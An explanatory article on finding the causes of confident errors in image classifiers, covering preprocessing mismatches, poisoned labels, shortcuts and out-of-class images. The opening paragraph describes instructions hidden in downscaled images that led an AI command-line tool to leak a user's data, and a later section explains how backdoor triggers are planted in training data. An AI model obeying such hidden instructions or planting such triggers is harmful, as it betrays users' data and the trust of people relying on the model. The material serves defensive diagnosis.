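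How often such attacks happen is unclear. idw's press release *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (August 2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, as saying that nobody had reported a case so far. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) later demonstrated the effect on working products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Instructions invisible at full size appeared when the system shrank the image, and the AI system then gave away a user's data. This demonstration by security researchers shows that products in use were vulnerable, but not how often real attacks occur.

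### Labels that someone has poisoned

Wrong training labels are usually accidents, but someone who can contribute to the training data can also plant them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a particular pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of the training images and usually gives them all the same label. The trained model then tends to choose that label for any image that contains the trigger, while behaving normally on other images. For one test in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed all their labels to one class.

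Suppose someone adds 300 photographs of foxes to a training set, each with a small logo in the corner and the label "blank". A year later, the same person submits a new photograph of a fox with that logo, and the model scores it 0.998 for "blank". The 300 training images are a case of label contamination, and the new photograph is an adversarial input. Correcting the labels and retraining would remove the error, and so would erasing the logo from the new photograph, but only retraining on the corrected labels would protect the system from later photographs with the logo. A replay test would not change the result because the processing is working correctly.

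The same error could happen without an attacker. If a brand of camera stamped its logo on every picture, and a faulty script labelled 300 of that brand's fox photographs "blank", the training data and the model could be identical to those produced by an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that, without assumptions about what natural images look like, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ImageNet model towards "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes a CIFAR-10 model towards "deer", although nobody planted either feature.

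Every method for finding triggers therefore depends on an assumption, such as that the poisoned images stand out in the network's features or that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. Their method flags the training images that contain that feature, so it could flag images of real antlers if antlers had the strongest effect. To establish intent, the analyst needs records of who supplied and who labelled the images. Those records don't change how to repair the model, but they help the analyst decide whether to check the same person's other contributions.

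Correcting labels is not always enough. In another test, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the model more likely to predict "cat". A label review would find nothing to correct because every label was right. Removing the doctored photographs would fix the problem, and adding many pictures of other subjects wearing hats might too.

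An attacker can also combine poisoning with the resizing trick, so that the trigger appears only after the training software shrinks the images. A reviewer who looks at the full-size photographs would not see it, so analysts should also view suspect training images at the size the model receives.

### A thin margin and a different decoder

Wrong labels in the training data can leave an image close to the decision boundary, and a different image decoder can then push it across. In a single two-class model, this rarely produces a confident error, because an image that has barely crossed the boundary has a score close to 0.5, well below any sensible threshold for high confidence.

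In a system with two models, however, a narrow choice by the first can lead to a confident error by the second. Suppose a detector finds animals, and a classifier then names whatever is in the top-ranked box. The people who labelled the detector's training data often marked rocks as animals, so the detector gives rocks high scores. In one photograph, the detector's scores depend on the labels and the decoder as follows:

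| Detector's training labels | Decoder | Fox's box | Rock's box | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 0.62 | 0.61 | fox |
| Original | Deployed | 0.60 | 0.61 | blank |
| Corrected | Training | 0.64 | 0.12 | fox |
| Corrected | Deployed | 0.62 | 0.12 | fox |

In the second row, the classifier receives a picture of the rock and scores it 0.997 for "blank". This score is reasonable for a picture of a rock, but the system has confidently rejected a photograph of a fox.

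The error required both the original labels and the deployed decoder, so fixing either one would correct it for this photograph. Restoring the decoder is quicker, but it leaves the fox ahead by only 0.01, so another small software change could bring the error back. Correcting the labels takes longer but gives the fox a lead of about 0.5 with either decoder. It makes sense to restore the decoder now and correct the labels before the next training run.

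### An example with 200 confident errors

The analyst can count how many errors in a group each test corrects. In an invented example, reviewers have confirmed that 200 high-scoring decisions are wrong, and the analyst has 200 control images that match the errors in source, predicted class and logit margin.

Replaying the stored files through the training software corrects 90 of the errors (45%) and changes the decision on 4 of the controls (2%). If chance also corrected 2% of the errors, it would account for about 4 of the 90, so the processing is a well-supported cause of most of those errors.

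The analyst keeps the restored processing and turns to the other 110 errors. Reviewers check the labels of similar training images and correct the wrong ones. The developers then train ten models on the corrected labels and ten on the unchanged ones, all with different random seeds. An error counts as fixed if at least six of the ten models judge the image correctly. Retraining fixes 40 errors with the corrected labels and 15 with the unchanged ones. If the 15 are all among the 40, the label corrections account for about 25. The other 15 seem to come from chance in the deployed model's training run. Without retraining on the unchanged labels, the analyst would have attributed all 40 errors to wrong labels.

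That leaves 70 errors. To look for signs of an attack, the analyst recompresses each image slightly, which changes the model's decision on 20 of them. For comparison, the analyst does the same to 70 natural errors with similar scores and predicted classes, from a validation set that no outsider could have altered. The decision changes on 18 of those. The two rates, 29% and 26%, are so close that the test gives no evidence of an attack.

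| Result | Errors |
|---|---|
| Replay corrects the error | 90 |
| Retraining corrects it even with unchanged labels | 15 |
| Only retraining with corrected labels fixes it | 25 |
| Still wrong | 70 |
| Total | 200 |

The 20 changed decisions could have looked suspicious without the natural errors for comparison, but the analyst has no reason to call any of the 70 images an attack, especially as attacks are probably rare in most collections. With only 70 images in each group, though, the real difference between the groups' rates of changed decisions could be anywhere from about −12 to +18 percentage points. A few of the 70 could therefore be attacks, and some attacks survive recompression, so the files' histories are still worth checking.

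### Testing both repairs together

These counts depend on the order of the tests. If either restoring the processing or correcting the labels would have fixed an error on its own, the error is counted as fixed by the replay because the replay came first. A two-by-two design removes this dependence by testing every combination of the two repairs on the same errors.

The design requires no extra training. The developers already have ten models trained on unchanged labels and ten trained on corrected labels, so the analyst only has to run the images through each model twice, once with the deployed processing and once with the training processing. Suppose the analyst sets aside the 15 errors that new seeds fixed, and the other 185 give these results:

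| Errors remaining | Unchanged labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed processing | 185 | 138 |
| Training processing | 95 | 70 |

Restoring the processing first fixes 90 errors, and correcting the labels then fixes 25 more. In the opposite order, correcting the labels fixes 47 and restoring the processing fixes 68 more. The total is 115 either way, but 22 errors count toward whichever cause is corrected first.

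The four totals still hide some of the joint causes, so the analyst should also look at the pattern for each image:

| Processing alone | Labels alone | Both repairs | Errors | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | 60 | Processing caused the error |
| Not fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 17 | Labels caused the error |
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 30 | The error needed both faults |
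| Not fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | 8 | Either fault was enough |
| Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | 70 | Neither repair helps |

As in the photograph of the fox and the rock, both faults were necessary for the 30 errors in the third row, so repairing either one is enough. For the 8 errors in the fourth row, either fault was sufficient, so repairing only one would not have corrected the error. Anyone who tested the repairs separately on the original system would have wrongly ruled out both faults for these 8 errors. In all, 38 errors had joint causes, but the totals indicate only 22 because the two kinds partly cancel out (30 − 8 = 22).

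When several wrong training labels cause an error together, correcting any one of them may not remove it. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) compares this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, where every vote for the winner contributed but changing any one of them would not have changed the result. The paper's method considers many alternative sets of labels and scores each label based on how often changing it alone would decide the outcome. The paper calls this score the label's probability of sufficiency.

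When Chakarov and colleagues corrected labels in descending order of this score, results on validation data improved steadily until the score fell to about 0.28. Changing labels with lower scores made the results worse. They tested the method on logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which are much simpler than deep networks.

Averaging the two orders in the example gives a similar kind of score, with 79 errors attributed to the processing and 36 to the labels. A manager might use these figures to divide blame or budget, but deciding what to repair requires the individual patterns. Restoring the processing fixes 90 errors quickly, correcting the labels as well fixes 25 more, and the remaining 70 need another explanation.

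The combined effect of real faults also can't be predicted by adding up their separate effects. In *SysNoise*, a model that assigns a class to every pixel lost 3.06 points of accuracy from one software difference and 4.02 from another, but only 4.51 from all the differences together, including several minor ones. For some object detectors, two similar differences together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

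The same design can also test for attacks when an unaltered copy of each image exists. This doubles the combinations from four to eight, but running both copies through the existing models still takes little time. For example, it would show that the error on the altered cat image happens only when the altered file is used with the vulnerable resizing method.

### Which tests to run first

The cheapest tests should generally come first, except that the analyst should begin by saving any evidence that might disappear. A reasonable order is:

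1. Save the original files, the arrays the model received, the deployed weights, the library versions and the upload logs. This should cover some correctly judged images too, since they will serve as controls.
2. Check the reference labels, and confirm that the deployed weights are the ones the developers evaluated.
3. Look at each file beside the array that the model received, and group the errors by device, software version, source and date.
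4. Replay the errors and the controls.
5. Check the remaining errors for signs of an attack, using file histories, earlier copies and a comparison with natural errors.
6. Review the labels of similar training images, for the errors and for the controls.
7. Retrain on corrected and unchanged labels, then run the two-by-two design.

Saving the evidence comes first because a service may delete its upload logs after a few weeks, and an automatic update can replace the software that made the error. Training data usually lasts longer, so the label tests can wait. If the developers are about to discard the dataset or the saved checkpoints, those should also be saved first.

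The replay comes before the label review partly because it leaves reviewers fewer labels to check. If they read the labels of the 20 most similar training images for each error, 200 errors require 4,000 checks and 110 require 2,200. Retraining takes about the same resources for 110 errors as for 200, but it needs the most of any test, and an earlier result may make it unnecessary.

In the worked example, the analyst tested for an attack after retraining, which left fewer images to compare. It is usually better to test before retraining, because outside evidence of an attack can disappear and the comparison with natural errors takes minutes once the analyst has collected them. A few attacks might be harder to notice among all 110 errors, so the analyst can repeat the comparison on the 70 that remain after retraining.

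An urgent problem can justify making a repair before investigating. If a moderation system is passing prohibited images because of a resizing fault, the operator should change the resizing method straight away. But the operator should first save the suspect files, because the errors that drew attention to them will stop after the change. The operator should also save a working copy of the faulty software, which the two-by-two design requires.

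## Confident errors that pass all three checks

In the worked example, 70 of the 200 confident errors remained after both repairs, and the analyst found no sign of an attack on them. A model can make such errors because it has learned a rule that works on nearly all of its training images but fails on some new ones. Its score can be just as high when the rule fails. This can happen even when every training label is correct, nobody has altered the image and the deployed processing matches the training processing.

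### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain et al., 2021) cites a skin-cancer classifier that was accurate on benchmark images but based its decisions on whether the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists had placed rulers beside lesions they already suspected were cancerous. A harmless mole beside a ruler could therefore get a high cancer score, even though every training label was correct.

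Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into their training set by placing every bird against a sky background and every dog against a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time.

Shortcuts can also come from equipment. If a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to move, any trace the scanner leaves in its images will predict illness. Image models can detect traces of compression and resizing, but these become shortcuts only if they are correlated with the label in the training data and the model relies on them.

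Suppose a wildlife project has some old cameras on a windy ridge, which print the date on a black strip along the bottom of each frame and compress their files heavily. Moving grass triggers them so often that 1,980 of their 2,000 training photographs really are blank. If the model judges these photographs by the strip or the compression alone, it will give them all a score of about 0.99 (1,980/2,000) for "blank". It will give the same score to a new photograph of a fox from one of these cameras.

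None of the three checks would find this fault. The labels are right, the file is as the camera saved it, and a replay reproduces the error because the strip and the compression are already in the original. Measured accuracy will not reveal the fault either if the test photographs come from the same cameras, because the model will be right on about 99% of them.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

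Carter and colleagues use the word overinterpretation for a confident decision based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. To look for it, they repeatedly hid the pixels whose removal lowered the model's score least, until just enough remained to keep the score above a threshold.

Three networks trained on CIFAR-10 needed less than 5% of the image on average, or about 50 pixels, to give a score of 0.99. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for a score of 0.9. Many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for some street signs, they were in the sky.

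Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see the full images. One of the networks, ResNet20, classified its own reduced test images with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for full images, but did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels.

These results show that a few pixels are enough for a high score. They do not prove that the network relies on only those pixels when given the whole image, since a mostly hidden image is unlike anything in its training data. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the reduced images alone. These were about as accurate on reduced test images as the originals were on full ones, which suggests that the pixels contain patterns that predict the class.

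That argument has a weakness. The first network determined which pixels were kept, so their arrangement might encode its answer, and the second network could learn to decode it. This is consistent with another result, in which one ResNet18 classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on full images from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues instead interpret this result as evidence that each network relies on its own set of patterns.

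With this method, misclassified images also needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones to reach the same score, even though the networks' generally lower confidence in them should have raised the number needed. This is a difference between averages, so it can't identify individual errors.

Two remedies helped somewhat. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Hiding a random 20% of the pixels, in both training and use, raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones from 92.5% to 91.0%. A network trained against adversarial inputs still gave confident answers from meaningless pixels.

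### Images from outside the training classes

A model can give one of its classes a high softmax score even when the image belongs to none of them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a test set of such images called ImageNet-O. They took a larger ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 standard classes, kept images that a ResNet-50 network scored highly for one of the classes it knew, and picked 2,000 of these by hand. Other networks of the time often gave these images higher scores than they gave to images from their own classes.

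ImageNet-O is less useful for many current models. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger collection, and several popular classifiers are now pretrained on that collection.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer test, which started with 2,597 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling had not assigned to any class. Two annotators examined each one using a reverse image search, an AI-written description and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 of the photographs show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but ImageNet labels the photograph "electric ray". Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

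Detectors for out-of-class images score each image and reject those below a threshold. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of images from the known classes pass, then measures how many out-of-class images also pass. On the 655 photographs, the best classifier trained on ImageNet let through 64.4%, even with the most favourable of 21 detectors. ResNet-50 let through 80.2%. No combination in the study, including those with vision-language models, got below 51%.

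Detection looks much better on easier test sets. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the vision-language model CLIP let through an average of 32.9% of the images across four other sets. The new photographs are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for members of an ImageNet class. The rates also don't measure confident errors, since an image can pass a detector without getting a softmax score above 0.99.

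Reviewers of reference labels can spot a missing class quite easily if their form includes the answer "none of these classes". Correcting existing labels won't fix the problem, but the developers can add the missing class, or train the model on a varied "other" class and send doubtful images to a person.

### Unaltered photographs that fool many models

Some photographs belong to a known class and still fool many models. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 of them in a second test set, ImageNet-A, which covers 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded photographs from public websites and deleted any that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops. They also deleted any for which either network gave the true class a score above 15%. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, used software to narrow them to 1,452, and selected 80 of those by hand.

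DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, was right on only about 2% of ImageNet-A, compared with over 90% for ordinary images of the same classes. The photographs had therefore exposed weaknesses that it shared with the network used to select them. Many of the mistakes look like shortcuts. One network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with a score of 0.9994, though the photograph contained no pumpkin or carved face. Networks also associated snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. Successive frames of a swimming alligator received labels from unrelated classes.

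The 2% figure is now history. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a family of image models, includes these scores:

| Model | Weights in the image encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 55.0% |
| PE-core B | 0.1 billion | 62.4% |
| PE-core L | 0.3 billion | 89.0% |
| PE-core G | 1.9 billion | 92.6% |

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) puts human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, so the largest model does about as well as people. Small differences in accuracy near the top mean little because roughly a tenth of the labels may be wrong. The photographs also came from public websites, so some may have been among the billions of training images. The small models still fail on 38–55% of the set, which matters for systems that run on phones or cameras.

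ImageNet-A contains only photographs chosen because a model failed on them, so it does not show how often such errors happen. Not all of these failures are confident errors, because the selection required a low score for the true class but not a high score for a wrong one.

The set is relevant to the search for attacks because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, someone who wants to fool a model could copy its known natural errors. That person might upload an ordinary photograph of a kind the model usually gets wrong, and comparing it with the original file would reveal no changes.

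### What heat maps revealed in 2020

Heat maps seem a natural way to look for a shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 methods of making them. For the network trained with birds on skies and dogs on bamboo, they compared each method's maps of 190 images with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

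They then used a less strict standard, which weighted the background by each method's map of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The maps therefore revealed the shortcut, at least to people who knew what they had planted. A compression trace would be harder to find this way because it covers the whole image, leaving no particular region to mark.

The maps were little help in finding wrong labels, because a training image produced nearly the same map (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) whether the network had trained on its correct label or a wrong one.

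Saliency maps could look sensible even when the network was broken. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the VGG-16 network with starting values, one layer at a time from the top, the maps from several methods barely changed. In another test, pictures of clothes produced similar-looking maps from a network trained on clothes and from one trained on ImageNet, although the pixel rankings from the two networks were almost unrelated.

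The 54 people in the user study acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for the three kinds of heat map.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
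|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, overwhelmingly because of its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can easily recognise a wrong dog breed. Testers who could not judge the predictions themselves, for instance on unfamiliar medical scans, might rely more on the maps.

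A later experiment gives some support to the finding about planted shortcuts. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs, some of them with a red dot in the corner of the cat pictures. For 20 images per model, they blacked out everything the heat map marked as unimportant and asked a vision-language model whether the rest justified the prediction. They report a correlation of −0.70 between the type of training and the share of images with a wrong prediction or a poor rating, and conclude that the models trained with the dot had more problems.

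The negative sign fits that conclusion only if they coded training with the dot as the lower value. The measure also counts wrong predictions, so the maps may account for only part of the result. Nguyen and colleagues did not test mislabelled images, so their work is not evidence for or against the 2020 result on wrong labels.

### Vision-language models as selectors

Some systems select images by asking a vision-language model a question, such as "Does this photograph show a fox?", and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The model can fail because it does not use what the picture shows, or because it lacks a fact needed to answer the question.

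Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much six of these models use the relevant part of a picture. Software located the object that the question was about and blurred it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{blur}}(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ for the original picture and $p_{\text{blur}}(a)$ is its probability after blurring. If the probability of "no fox" falls from 0.995 to 0.99, the index is about 0.002, and if it falls to 0.60, the index is about 0.48.

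The index was below 0.05 for between 40% and 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models still used the pictures to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole image in a test of Qwen3-VL-8B, the index stayed below 0.05 for only 6% of the questions.

For 83 questions with a low index, a simple classifier using only the features from each model's image encoder correctly distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time. The models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of the same questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the change but the language part of the model does not use it. The evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because an encoder could detect blur without capturing the detail that the question asks about.

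Zhang shows six cases in which three models all gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.99 and an index below 0.01. In some, the models answered that a clearly visible object was absent. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But the models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. An analyst who checks one vision-language model against another may therefore find that both are confidently wrong.

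A low index does not mean an answer is wrong. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.5% of questions incorrectly in the fifth where it was least sensitive and none in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another, it answered 15% incorrectly in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive fifth. The index is most useful for sorting errors that the analyst has already confirmed.

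In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to separate failures of recognition from missing knowledge. They tested four models on 6,979 questions that require both recognition and knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. To check recognition, they asked whether the picture showed the true subject and then whether it showed each of three similar ones. A model passed only if it answered "yes" for the true subject and "no" for the other three. If it passed but had got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the subject's name in it.

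| Outcome | Animals and plants | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reliably recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only with the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the table includes all errors, whatever the model's confidence. Missing knowledge was usually the most common problem. The team made the questions hard on purpose by removing any that one of the models could answer without the picture. The team calls the outcomes operational labels, not proven causes. For example, a model might recognise a moth too vaguely to recall where it lives.

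GPT-5 then supplied help that matched the predicted problem, such as the subject's name or a relevant fact, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. So the models could use the help, but some of that help might have worked even where the prediction was wrong.

An analyst can use the same questions on a selector. Suppose a system selects photographs of species that are invasive in Britain, and it confidently rejects one of a muntjac, a small deer from Asia. The analyst asks whether the animal is a muntjac, then whether it is a roe deer, a fallow deer or a red deer. If the model gets all four right, the analyst asks whether muntjac are invasive in Britain. A wrong answer points to a missing fact, which the operator can add to the instructions. If the model answers correctly, it has the fact but did not use it when it rejected the photograph, and asking it to name the animal first may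 help.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test of a suspected shortcut is to change that feature and nothing else. On the windy ridge, the analyst suspects the black strip, but the old cameras also compress their files heavily. The invented results below are for 100 fox photographs from the ridge that the model confidently labelled blank, and 100 from newer cameras that it classified correctly.

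| Photographs | Change | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ridge errors | Fill in the strip to match the ground above it | 62 became "fox" |
| 100 ridge errors | Fill in an equal band at the top | 6 became "fox" |
| 100 correct photographs | Add the black strip | 55 became "blank" |
| 100 correct photographs | Add a plain grey strip | 4 became "blank" |
| 100 correct photographs | Compress as heavily as the old cameras | 7 became "blank" |

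Removing the strip corrects many errors and adding it creates many, while the two placebos (the band at the top and the grey strip) change few decisions. Heavy compression alone has little effect, so the strip is the better explanation. But 38 of the 100 errors remained after the analyst removed the strip, so it does not explain them all. The model may also associate the ridge's grass with blank frames.

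Some features are harder to change in isolation. Moving a fox from snow to grass leaves cut edges and a shadow that falls the wrong way, and the model may react to those. For a fair comparison, the analyst would also paste the same fox onto a different snowy scene. Compression is harder still, because the analyst can add it to a clean photograph but can't restore the detail that an old camera has discarded.

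### Finding what the errors share

An analyst who does not suspect a particular feature can begin by grouping the errors. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) automates this. It uses a generative model, which turns short lists of numbers into pictures, to make slightly changed versions of the training images. It keeps the versions that the classifier gets wrong and groups them by how similar their numbers are. A person then looks at samples from each group, decides whether it is a real failure and gives the group one correct label.

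For a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy, the method found a group of 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h. Further training on images from the group corrected the error without reducing accuracy on the ordinary test set. The experiments covered only handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which are much simpler than wildlife photographs. The images the method finds are also artificial, so a failure on them still needs to be confirmed on real images.

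An analyst can group real errors by hand according to camera, weather, background or animal size. If there are too few errors, the analyst can search for more with adversarial distance, which also finds ordinary mistakes. Some property will always seem common among the errors, even if only by chance. If the analyst checks 40 properties at the usual 5% significance level, about two will pass even if none of them matters. The analyst therefore has to compare how common each property is among the errors and among control images, then test it on photographs that weren't used to find it.

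New photographs make the best test because the analyst can decide in advance which results would count against an explanation. On the ridge, the project could turn off the date strip on half of the old cameras, chosen at random, and wait for new photographs of foxes. If the model labels 39 of 60 fox photographs blank with the strip and 5 of 60 without it, the strip is responsible for many of the errors. If the rates are about equal, the explanation is wrong, even if it fitted the old photographs well.

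### When all three checks are negative

After three negative checks, it is tempting to conclude that the cause must be something else. That conclusion is only as strong as each check's ability to find its own cause. In this invented example, 1,000 confident errors have known causes, and the checks raise no false alarms:

| Cause | Errors | Share that the check finds | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
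| Wrong training labels | 300 | 25% | 225 |
| Adversarial input | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Preprocessing artifact | 250 | 90% | 25 |
| Something else | 400 | none | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 670 |

Of the 670 errors that pass all three checks, 400 (60%) have another cause. That is more than the original 40%, but a third of the errors that pass still come from wrong labels. The general formula is

$$P(\text{other} \mid \text{all negative}) = \frac{q}{q + \sum_k p_k (1 - d_k)}$$

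where $q$ is the share of errors with another cause, $p_k$ is the share due to cause $k$, and $d_k$ is the probability that the check for cause $k$ finds it.

The label check limits the result most here, because detection methods can miss both systematic mistakes and memorised labels. If retraining on carefully corrected labels found 90% of the label errors instead of 25%, only 475 errors would pass all three checks, and 84% of them would have another cause. But if the service had also deleted the original files, making replay impossible, all 250 preprocessing errors would pass too, and the share with another cause would fall to 57%, even with the better label check.

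Analysts rarely know these detection rates, and the proportions of causes are guesses. Writing them down is still useful because the calculation shows which check would be most worth improving. Analysts should record a check that nobody could run as "not tested", never as "negative".

Direct evidence for another cause is stronger than any number of negative checks, but it may not show where the fault began. The strip experiment shows that the model relies on the strip, but not how it learned to. If many of the ridge photographs labelled "blank" actually contained foxes, the experiment could have given the same result, and the cause would be wrong labels. The analyst should therefore check the labels of all 2,000 training photographs that have the strip before calling it a shortcut.
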